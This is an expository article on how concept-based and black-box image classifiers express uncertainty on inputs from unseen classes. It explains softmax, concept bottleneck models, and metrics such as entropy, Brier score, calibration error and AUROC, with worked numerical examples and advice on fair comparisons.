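# Uncertainty on unseen classes in concept-based and black-box classifiers

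## Classifiers, concepts and inputs from unseen classes

An image classifier assigns each photograph to one class from a list that its developers fixed before training. The list never covers everything a photograph could show. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, give the example of a diagnostic tool that has learned five skin conditions and then receives a picture of a sixth. The tool cannot answer "none of these", so it may classify the picture as one of the five. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) treats this outcome as inevitable for any model built only to choose among its known classes. For example, a model trained only on handwritten 0s and 1s has to classify a 2 as a 0 or a 1. An unseen class is one that is absent from training and therefore from the answers the model can give.

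Misclassifying an input from an unseen class does less harm if the output also indicates uncertainty, because a person can then review the case. Most classifiers are black boxes, which go from pixels to class without named intermediate values, and their users usually look for uncertainty in the class probabilities. Concept-based classifiers first estimate properties with human-readable names, such as "has stripes", and predict the class from those, so users can also look for uncertainty in the property estimates.

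### Why the probabilities always sum to one

For every class on its list, a classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are tiger, zebra and horse, and a blurred photograph of a tiger gets the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so softmax gives 66.5% for tiger, 24.5% for zebra and 9% for horse. Now suppose a photograph of a leopard gets −3, −4 and −5. Softmax gives the same percentages, because its division cancels any amount added to all the scores. The percentages therefore don't reflect the five-point drop in every score, which might have been a sign that the photograph came from an unseen class.

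The probabilities therefore sum to one because of the arithmetic, which is no evidence that a listed class is right. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, make the hidden condition explicit by writing the output as $p(y \mid x, y \in C)$, the probability of class *y* given the image *x* and given that the true class belongs to the known set *C*. Under this reading, the leopard's 66.5% means that if the image shows a tiger, a zebra or a horse, it probably shows a tiger. An open-set system, which may also answer "unknown", computes a score for whether the image belongs to a known class and accepts the classifier's answer only when that score clears a threshold. The traditional score is the largest softmax probability, but Vaze and colleagues preferred the largest raw score because softmax discards much of the information about how large the raw scores were.

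### Unseen classes and changed conditions

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the training data. The term covers two situations that call for opposite responses. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) illustrates them with a self-driving car whose vision system has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is an unseen class, which is called semantic shift, while a car at night is a known class under changed conditions, which is called covariate shift. The paper separates the two by dividing the attributes of an image into those that determine its category, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and those that can vary within a category, such as the background.

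A classifier should still label a known class photographed at night, if it can. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on OOD detection, counts known classes under changed conditions as in-distribution. For an unseen class, such as the bicycle, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that the model should make no prediction. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading methods of the time relied so heavily on changes in appearance that they easily mistook known classes in an unfamiliar style for unseen ones. It also found that simple statistics of low-level image features identify changed conditions almost perfectly. A detector can therefore do very well on a test whose unseen classes come from a visibly different collection of images by detecting differences in conditions such as lighting, rather than the unseen classes themselves.

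Unseen classes also differ in how closely they resemble the known ones. *COOkeD* calls an input near-OOD if only its class is new and far-OOD if its general appearance has also changed substantially. Near-OOD inputs are harder, though they vary in difficulty. For a model of North American birds, another species of sparrow is a harder test than a pelican.

### From attributes to concept bottlenecks

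The practice of predicting named properties from an image, and then the class from those properties, developed in large part from the problem of unseen classes. In *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) observed that the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object, but labelled image collections exist for very few. They proposed attribute-based classification, which replaces the training images of a new class with a description. The system learns to detect attributes such as shape and colour from images of other classes. A table lists the attributes of every class, including those with no images; for example, a zebra has stripes and no paws. Given a new photograph, the system estimates its attributes and chooses the class whose row fits them best. Lampert and colleagues showed that this works without any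 training images of the target classes.

This requires someone to have written a row describing the class. If a clinic receives a case of an unlisted disease, there is no description to match, and the classifier can at best signal that none of the existing rows fits.

Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers, describe attribute-based methods as related to today's concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out the standard version in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A CBM has two parts. The concept detector, *g*, turns the image *x* into a concept vector, with one value per concept. The label head, *f*, turns the concept vector into class probabilities. The prediction is therefore $f(g(x))$, and the label head receives no information about the image except the concept vector. For classifying birds, Koh and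 colleagues used a single linear layer as the label head, so each species' raw score is a weighted sum of concept values. A CBM still ends with a softmax, so its class probabilities must sum to one, as in a black-box classifier.

The detector uses a sigmoid function to give each concept a separate yes-or-no probability, and these probabilities need not sum to a fixed total. An animal with none of the listed properties can therefore get a low value for every concept.

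A hard concept value is 0 if the concept is absent and 1 if it is present. A soft value lies in between, and *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the probability that the concept is present given the image. A value of 0.6 for "has stripes" records uncertainty that would be lost by rounding to 1. Koh and colleagues' bird models often passed the detector's raw scores to the label head instead of probabilities, because a version that used probabilities was less accurate. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes leakage as information about the class that concept values carry beyond whether each concept is present, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that soft values are prone to it. For example, a detector might learn to output 0.7 for the stripes of tigers and 0.9 for those of zebras,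 so that the value also indicates which animal is in the image.

How much room there is for this depends on the training. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- In independent training, the detector learns to predict the concepts while the label head learns from the true concept annotations. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, the detector learns first, and the label head then learns from the detector's estimates, mistakes included.
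- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the error on the class plus λ times the error on the concepts. A small λ lets the concept values drift from their names wherever that helps the class prediction.

The jointly trained concept bottleneck model (CBM) misidentified the species in 19.9% of bird photographs, compared with 24.0% for the independently trained CBM and 24.3% for the sequentially trained one. A comparable black-box model misidentified 17.5%. All three CBMs had an average concept error of about 3%.

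A person can correct a CBM by overwriting a concept value and letting the label head recompute the class. Knab and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly assigns 0.8 to "bed" in a photograph of a living room. Setting the value to 0 changes the prediction from "bedroom" to "living room". Koh and colleagues tested correction on knee x-rays, where the model estimates ten clinical signs and then grades arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. They took the true values from the annotations rather than from a live radiologist. Correcting two signs cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model with a very small λ, however, replacing the estimates with the true values made the grades slightly worse. Its concept values did not quite match the concepts they were named after, which makes it harder to read uncertainty from them.

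### The birds and the animals

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), one of two image collections that recur in research on this subject, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators marked each photograph for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and, as Collins and colleagues point out, also recorded whether they were guessing, probably right or definitely right. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and cleaned them by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. The cleaned labels therefore describe the species rather than the photograph, and a detector trained on them can learn to give "black wings" a high value for any crow, even one whose wings are out of the frame.

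*Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. It uses the same classes and 85 attributes as the collection that Lampert and colleagues assembled in 2009. Its attributes, too, are assigned to whole classes. They are based on a table by the psychologist Daniel Osherson of how strongly people associate each property with each animal.

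*Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022) gives the standard divisions for work on unseen classes as 40 seen and 10 unseen animals for AwA2, and 150 seen and 50 unseen species for CUB. *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (2017) lists the leopard, the chimpanzee and the hippopotamus among the ten test animals in the original animal collection. For CUB, Vaze and colleagues instead kept 100 species as known and sorted the other 100 into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard species, based on how many attributes each shares with a known species.

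In their best-known robustness test, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species one kind of background in training and reshuffled the assignments for the test. The black-box model's error was 62.7%, while the CBMs' errors were between 48% and 50%. Koh and colleagues attribute the gap to several species sharing each concept, so that the detector learns it against several backgrounds. This is evidence about changed conditions for known classes. Because they held out no species, it does not establish how a CBM handles a bird of a new species.

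### Kinds of doubt and how to score them

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. If a branch hides the tail that distinguishes two species, further training cannot settle which one is in the picture. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as with an unseen species, and a few hundred labelled photographs of that species would remove it. In *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) make a related distinction between uncertainty that originates in known classes and uncertainty that originates in unseen ones. The two distinctions differ because epistemic uncertainty can also arise in a known class, such as a species with only three training photographs. A classifier could give two species a probability of 50% each either because the tail is hidden or because the species is new, so these probabilities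 do not identify the type of uncertainty.

To test whether a score picks out unseen classes, researchers compute it for a mixture of known-class and unseen-class inputs. The score may be one minus the largest probability, or the predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. (The Brier score instead measures how well the probabilities match the true outcome.) AUROC is the chance that a random unseen-class input scores higher than a random known-class input. Suppose four birds from known classes score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two from unseen classes score 0.5 and 0.8. The unseen-class bird scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of one known-class and one unseen-class bird, so the AUROC is 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

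AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a working system has to use one. FPR95 uses the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class inputs and gives the percentage of unseen-class inputs that it also accepts. If a classifier accepts 95 of 100 known birds and 60 of 100 unseen birds, its FPR95 is 60%. Lower is better. Some papers instead set the threshold to flag 95% of unseen-class inputs and count the false alarms among the known ones.

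Unseen classes are harder to detect when they resemble the known ones. In Vaze and colleagues' experiment on CUB, a black-box classifier scored by its largest raw score had an AUROC of 88.3% on the easy unseen species and 79.3% on the medium and hard ones together. Bahavan and colleagues, who trained their networks differently and used the largest softmax probability, got 73.2% on easy species and 68.4% on hard ones from a plain classifier. The levels are not comparable across the two studies, but both found lower scores on the harder species. The best of Bahavan and colleagues' improved methods reached only 72.6% on the hard species. The number of unseen classes matters far less. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday images, Vaze and colleagues found that raising the number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the score by about 0.6 points, while choosing classes similar to the known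 ones lowered it by five or six.

The central question is whether the concept values in a CBM reveal an input from an unseen class better than the class probabilities do. If they help at all, they should help most when a new species resembles a known one. For a model trained on tigers, zebras and horses, a leopard has a new combination of concepts, claws and no stripes. The concept vector can represent that combination, whereas softmax must divide all the probability among the three known classes. But the stripe detector learned what stripes look like only from tigers and zebras, so it may well respond to the leopard's spotted coat with 0.9 for "has stripes", and the concept vector would then describe an ordinary tiger.

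## What entropy and the Brier score measure

Predictive entropy and the Brier score each reduce a list of class probabilities to a single number, and papers on uncertainty often report them side by side. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, but the Brier score also depends on the image's true class, which makes it awkward to apply to an unseen class.

### Two predictions worked through

For a classifier with *K* classes, the predictive entropy of a prediction *p* is

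$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln *K*, when all *K* classes are equally likely. For three classes the maximum is 1.099. Some papers use base-2 logarithms or divide by the maximum, so entropies from different papers may be on different scales.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for weather forecasts. The multi-class version is

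$$B(p, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Researchers average it over the test images. It runs from 0 to 2, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes, and lower is better.

Suppose a classifier of tigers, zebras and horses gives one photograph the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and another (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). In the first prediction, tiger contributes −0.90 × ln 0.90 = 0.0948 to the entropy, and the other two classes contribute 0.1498 each. If the photograph does show a tiger, the Brier score is 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015. The same arithmetic gives the other values:

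| | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.394 | 1.089 |
| Brier score if the image shows a tiger | 0.015 | 0.540 |
| Brier score if it shows a zebra or a horse | 1.715 | 0.740 |

The entropy of the second prediction is 99% of the maximum, even though tiger is still the most probable class. The Brier score of the confident prediction is more than 100 times as high when it is wrong as when it is right, whereas the score of the hesitant prediction is about the same in both cases.

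Papers use different formulas for the Brier score, so a score is hard to interpret unless the paper gives its formula. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also divides by the number of classes, which turns 0.015 into 0.005. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) distinguishes the classic score from two others, one based on the probability of the predicted class and one on that of the true class. For the confident and correct prediction, both would be 0.10² = 0.01. For two-class tasks, most papers use the squared error of only one of the two probabilities, which gives half the classic score.

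### Why honest probabilities score best

A model cannot improve its expected Brier score by overstating or understating its confidence. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, works this out for two-class tasks, using the squared error of one probability. If an event has a true probability *q* and the model states *p*, the expected score is

$$p^2 - 2pq + q = (p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

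The term *q*(1 − *q*) does not depend on the model's probability *p*, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the expected score is lowest only when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Suppose 70% of photographs as blurred as this one show a tiger. The expected score is then 0.21 for a probability of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5, and 0.30 for 1. The average absolute error is not strictly proper, as Hoessly points out. In this example, it is 0.42 for the correct probability of 0.7 but only 0.30 for an overconfident probability of 1.

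With more than two classes, the term that the model cannot change becomes the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ*q*ₖ². *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) identifies it as the aleatoric part of the Brier score, which is due to ambiguity in the input. If the prediction (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) is exactly right for a set of ambiguous photographs, its expected score on them is 0.66, and no other prediction would do better.

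The score therefore depends heavily on how hard the test cases are. Hoessly simulated patients and compared two sets of predictions. Perfect predictions of each person's probability of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168. Predictions of osteoporosis that overstated everyone's risk by 0.1 had a better median score, 0.064, because only 7% of people in the data had the condition and most risks were close to zero. For the same reason, a low score for a CBM on 50 kinds of animal is no evidence that it beats a black-box model with a higher score on 200 species of bird.

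### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes out the two-class version. Group the predictions by the probability they state, and let $p_b$ be the stated probability in group *b*, $o_b$ the share of cases in the group where the event happened, $n_b$ the size of the group, and $o$ the share over all *n* cases. Then

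$$BS = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_b n_b (p_b - o_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_b n_b (o_b - o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{o(1 - o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures calibration and, despite its name, is better when lower. Resolution measures how well the model sorts the cases, and it is higher when the groups differ more in how often the event happened. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the test set divides between the two outcomes, not on the model's confidence.

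Take 100 photographs, half of them of tigers. A classifier gives 50 of them a 0.9 probability of showing a tiger, and 40 of those do. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.2, and 10 of those show tigers. The 0.2 is exactly right and the 0.9 is too high by 0.1, so reliability is half of 0.1², or 0.005. The shares of tigers in the two groups, 80% and 20%, are both 30 points from the overall 50%, so resolution is 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.25. The Brier score is 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165. (The split is exact only if all cases in a group have the same stated probability. Researchers who group by ranges, such as 0.8 to 0.9, get an approximation.)

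### A low Brier score is not the same as good calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, say, it is right in 80% of the cases where it states 0.8. The usual measure of any mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into *M* bins by their largest probability and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026), who used 20 bins for a classifier of galaxy shapes, write it as

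$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N} \, |a_m - \hat{p}_m|$$

where bin *m* holds $n_m$ of the *N* predictions, $a_m$ is their accuracy and $\hat{p}_m$ their average confidence.

Suppose a task has two equally common classes. One model always gives each class a probability of 0.5. A second model gives its chosen class 0.95 and is right 90% of the time for each class. Again counting the squared error of one probability, the second model's Brier score is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.0925.

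| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.95, right 90% of the time | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0925 | 0.05 |

The model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless. The other model is overconfident by five percentage points but has a much better Brier score, because its gain in resolution far outweighs its loss in reliability.

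Despite this, the 2025 review of calibration metrics treats a lower Brier score as a sign that a model is well calibrated, which Hoessly lists as a common misconception. As the review says, the square root of the score is an upper limit on the calibration error, so a score very close to zero does guarantee good calibration. But the limit is loose for scores like those in the table, where the square root of 0.0925 is 0.30, six times the actual error of 0.05. Hoessly's simulations also show that biased and unbiased predictions can get the same score. Adding 0.1 to every true probability produced a median Brier score of 0.176, and so did adding or subtracting 0.1 at random. The average prediction was too high by 0.095 in the first case and correct in the second.

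*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that the Brier score favours confident models over well-calibrated ones. That is true of the two models in the table, but only because the confident one is usually right. If it still output 0.95 but were right only 60% of the time, its score would be 0.3625, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always outputting 0.5.

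Calibration error has its own weaknesses. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the image and predicting from the overall class frequencies. Errors within a bin can also cancel. If half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 89% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 81% of the time, confidence and accuracy both average 85% and the bin adds nothing to the ECE. It makes sense to report both measures, since a model that ignores the image would get a poor Brier score.

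### When no label is correct

Suppose the classifier of tigers, zebras and horses gives a leopard the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The entropy is 0.394, just as it was for a tiger. Entropy does not depend on the true class, so it cannot show whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. It therefore does not measure calibration, on either known or unseen classes.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does use the true class, but it gives almost no information on unseen classes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) counts every input from an unseen class as a failure by definition. Accuracy is then zero in every bin, and the ECE is the average of the largest probability assigned to each input. With three classes it cannot fall below one third, even if the model gives all three equal probability. If the test mixes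 known and unseen classes, the ECE depends on the mixture. A model that assigns 0.9 to its prediction for each of 80 known animals and gets 72 right has an ECE of zero. If the test also includes 20 leopards, an unseen class, and the model again assigns 0.9 to each prediction, the ECE rises to 0.18.

The Brier score has a different problem, which is that the formula needs a 1 for the true class and the leopard has no place to put it. One workaround is to set every $y_k$ to zero, on the grounds that none of the listed classes is present. The score is then

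$$\sum_k (p_k - 0)^2 = \sum_k p_k^2$$

This gives 0.815 for (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.34 for (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). Another workaround is to compare the prediction with a uniform target, in which each class has a probability of 1/*K*:

$$\sum_k \left(p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2 = \sum_k p_k^2 - \tfrac{2}{K}\sum_k p_k + \tfrac{1}{K} = \sum_k p_k^2 - \tfrac{1}{K}$$

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one. Both scores fall by one third, to 0.482 and 0.007. Since the two workarounds differ only by a constant, they always rank models in the same order.

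Both formulas use only the model's own probabilities for the photograph. The sum of squares is one minus the Gini impurity of the prediction, so both workarounds measure how spread out the prediction is, as entropy does. Reporting entropy and one of these "Brier scores" on unseen classes therefore measures much the same property twice, although the two can disagree on particular cases. For example, (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) is more spread out than (0.50, 0.50, 0) by entropy (0.819 against 0.693) but less spread out by the sum of squares (0.535 against 0.50), which is higher for more concentrated predictions.

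Liu and colleagues argue for the uniform target by treating prediction on unfamiliar inputs as a game in which the model gives its probabilities and an opponent then picks the label that gives the worst score. With three classes, a uniform prediction has a Brier score of 0.667 whichever label is picked. Every other prediction has a higher worst-case score, such as 0.74 for (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and 1.715 for (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) contains an earlier version of the argument and explains that it would fail with calibration error in place of the Brier score, because infinitely many predictions could then be equally good.

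The proof assumes that the true label is on the list, so strictly speaking it covers a tiger in bewildering conditions but not a leopard. This matters little in practice, because a uniform prediction also has the lowest possible score against a target of all zeros. A more serious limit, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the worst case is too pessimistic when the new class resembles a known one. In their example, a model trained on trucks is shown a pickup truck, and a non-uniform prediction is still sensible. Similarly, a leopard is closer to a tiger than to a horse, so a prediction that leans towards tiger reflects a real similarity, but scoring against a uniform target counts that leaning as error.

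The full solution also needs the probability that an input is of a familiar kind. It weights the classifier's prediction by that probability and gives the remaining weight to a uniform prediction. If the classifier predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the chance that the input is familiar is 25%, the result is (0.475, 0.2625, 0.2625). The formula doesn't provide the 25%, and estimating it is the hard part of recognising an unseen class.

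The remaining option is to add a class called "none of these". The leopard then has a valid label, and the Brier score is strictly proper again. An ordinary softmax classifier gives the new class no probability, so its score on a leopard is the sum of squares plus 1, and predictions rank the same as they do with an all-zero label. To do better, a model needs a basis for giving the new class some probability. Developers can train it on photographs of other animals, although those animals are then no longer unseen. They can also take the probability from a separate detector. If the detector gives an 80% chance of an unseen class, the prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.18, 0.01, 0.01, 0.80). Its Brier score is 0.073 if the animal is a leopard and 1.313 if it is a tiger, so the score now depends on whether the detector was right.

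The Brier score depends on the share of test images that come from unseen classes. Suppose a model always gives "none of these" a probability of 0.1. The squared error of that probability averages 0.09 if 10% of the images are from unseen classes and 0.41 if half are, even though the model is the same. Scores are therefore comparable only on the same mix of seen and unseen classes, which should resemble the mix expected in use.

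### Why higher entropy on unseen classes is not better detection

A common way to compare two models is to average their entropy on unseen classes and prefer the higher figure. But a detector has to separate unseen classes from known ones, and a model can have high entropy on both. Suppose model A has a mean entropy of 0.9 on known classes and 1.0 on unseen ones, while model B has 0.1 and 0.6. Model A has the higher entropy on unseen classes, but the individual values might look like this, for classifiers with ten classes:

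| | Known-class inputs | Unseen-class inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70, 0.80, 1.00, 1.10 | 0.75, 0.95, 1.05, 1.25 | 62.5% |
| Model B | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 1.00 | 93.8% |

For model A, the unseen-class input has the higher entropy in 10 of the 16 possible pairs. For model B it does in 15.

Comparing the gaps between the means is also unreliable, although it would have picked the right model here (0.1 against 0.5). If every known-class input has an entropy of 0.1 and four unseen-class inputs have 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 2.25, the means are again 0.1 and 0.6. But the model is more certain on three of the four unseen-class inputs than on any known-class input, and the AUROC is 25%, worse than guessing. Conversely, a gap of 0.1 is enough for perfect separation if the values in each group lie close together.

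Rescaling alone can also raise the mean entropy. In a two-class model, dividing all the raw scores by a constant greater than one makes every prediction less confident but keeps the entropies in the same order. For example, two inputs whose raw scores for the two classes differ by 4 and by 2 have entropies of 0.09 and 0.37. Dividing the scores by four raises the entropies to 0.58 and 0.66. The mean nearly triples, but for any threshold that separated the two inputs before, there is an equivalent one that separates them after rescaling.

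Recent work still relies partly on mean entropy. Prakash and colleagues trained their galaxy classifier on nine shapes and tested it on others, such as merging galaxies. Under a new training method, the mean entropy on the unseen shapes rose from about −0.358 to −0.22 on a logarithmic scale, which they interpret as more appropriate doubt. But the method multiplies the model's scores by ten during training and drops the factor afterwards, which by itself raises the entropy of every prediction, including those for familiar shapes. Their better evidence is the reduced overlap between familiar and unseen shapes and a higher detection rate at a fixed threshold.

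Möller and de Boissière (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for classification tasks in the Rubin big data era*, used the difference in mean entropy as their test. They trained three networks to classify exploding stars by how their brightness changes over time, then gave them brightness records that were reversed, shuffled or random. Mean entropy was 0.01 to 0.10 higher for the reversed and shuffled records than for real ones, but 0.02 lower for the random records in all three networks. Möller and de Boissière conclude that their networks' confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs. The means are compatible with that conclusion for the reversed and shuffled records but not for the random ones, and without the spread of the values it is impossible to tell how many unfamiliar records a threshold would catch.

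Jaeger and colleagues show that calibration and ranking are independent. A perfectly calibrated model can be unable to rank its cases, and a model can rank them perfectly even if its scores are badly calibrated. To set aside the most doubtful 20% of images, developers need only a good ranking and a threshold chosen on a validation set. Calibration matters when a person reads the score itself, such as a doctor who wants to know what "90%" means.

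### What a fair comparison must report

A flawed test setup can invalidate a comparison between an interpretable model and a black-box one. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, used a sound procedure to test a rule-based label head on CUB and AwA2. They divided the classes into five groups and withheld one group at a time from both the concept detector and the label head. Withholding it from the label head alone would not be enough, because if leopards are the unseen class, a concept detector that learned spots from photographs of leopards has already seen them. The same problem arises if the detector builds on a network pretrained on the unseen class. The researchers also gave every detection method the same concept vectors and chose the thresholds using only known classes.

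Comparing a CBM with a black-box model requires more controls than comparing methods within a CBM. Both models need the same underlying image network and training images, and they must be evaluated with the same detection scores. If researchers measure how far a CBM's concept vector lies from those of known classes but use only softmax entropy for the black-box model, the CBM may perform better because of the distance measure rather than the concepts. Researchers should compute entropy for both models and also apply the distance measure to the black-box model's internal features.

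The results should then include at least the following:

- Accuracy on the known classes. Jaeger and colleagues warn that some methods of estimating confidence change the classifier itself. A method that makes it worse can add mistakes that are easy to detect and so appear better at detecting mistakes.
- The Brier score and calibration error on known classes only, with the formula and the number of bins. If the researchers recalibrate one model after training, they should recalibrate the other.
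- AUROC for unseen against known classes, together with results at a threshold, because the two can favour different methods. On AwA2, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's method rejected the largest share of unseen animals at its chosen threshold but had an FPR95 of 75.8%, against about 54% for two distance-based methods. Researchers should also state which definition of FPR95 they use.
- The share of unseen-class inputs in the test. Some papers report AUPR-Out, which summarises over all thresholds what share of the flagged inputs really are from unseen classes. Random flagging scores 50% on this measure if half the inputs are from unseen classes and 10% if a tenth are.
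- The error rate among the cases that the model decides by itself, at several levels of coverage. Suppose a test has 72 known animals that the model classifies correctly, 8 that it gets wrong and 20 unseen ones. If it passes 18 of the unseen animals and 7 of its mistakes to a person, it decides 75 cases and gets 3 wrong, an error rate of 4% at 75% coverage. Jaeger and colleagues recommend averaging this error rate over all thresholds. For tests of unseen classes, they would first remove the known images that the model misclassifies, because the usual test gives a method credit for being confident about them.
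- Separate results for unseen classes that resemble the known ones, for those that don't, and for known classes under changed conditions.
- The variation between repeated runs. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained their concept detector from three random starting points. On CUB, their method was 2.3 AUROC points behind the best alternative, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 3.0 points, so the order of the two is uncertain.

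Rounding can also distort the comparison. When a model is very confident, a computer may round its largest probability to exactly 1, so all predictions rounded this way are tied. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect for a large image model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. At the usual 32-bit precision, rounding errors affected 82% of predictions, and the AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% at 64-bit precision. Rounding alone could make an interpretable model beat a very confident black-box model by several points.

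## How black-box classifiers respond to unseen classes

A black-box classifier cannot predict an unseen class, but an image from one may still produce unusual probabilities, unusual values inside the network, or disagreement between several networks. Researchers have turned each of these into a score for flagging unfamiliar inputs. They have to compare concept values with these scores because the scores don't require concept annotations.

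### Why softmax can be confident about an unfamiliar image

Softmax exponentiates raw scores, which turns moderate differences between them into large differences between probabilities. With ten classes, a class whose raw score is 3 higher than each of the others gets 69%, and a lead of 5 gives it 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give this as the reason classifiers rarely spread their probability evenly on unfamiliar inputs. When they tested a classifier of handwritten digits, its largest probability averaged 91% on random noise and 92% on typeface characters.

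However, real digits usually got even higher probabilities. The largest probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90% and from typeface characters with an AUROC of 85%. A probability of 91% was useless as an estimate of the chance of being right, but comparing it with the probabilities digits usually get still helped tell digits from other inputs. Later work on unfamiliar inputs has used the largest probability as its baseline.

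Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for a large family of networks. A ReLU network is built from units that replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the raw score of class *k* is

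$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that region. The gap between the highest score and any other grows in proportion to α, so softmax pushes the largest probability towards 100%. Suppose $v_k \cdot x$ is 1.0 for tiger, 0.8 for zebra and 0.5 for horse, and the constants $a_k$ are zero. The probability of tiger is 41% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in the region, and it then holds for almost every starting input.

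Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant, does not solve the problem. If the constant is 5, confidence still reaches the same level, but at five times the distance. Hein and colleagues also showed that not all classifiers have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each raw score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and these similarities fade with distance. Far from the data, all the scores approach zero and the probabilities become equal.

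Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test its practical relevance, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixels to the valid range, and more than 98% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

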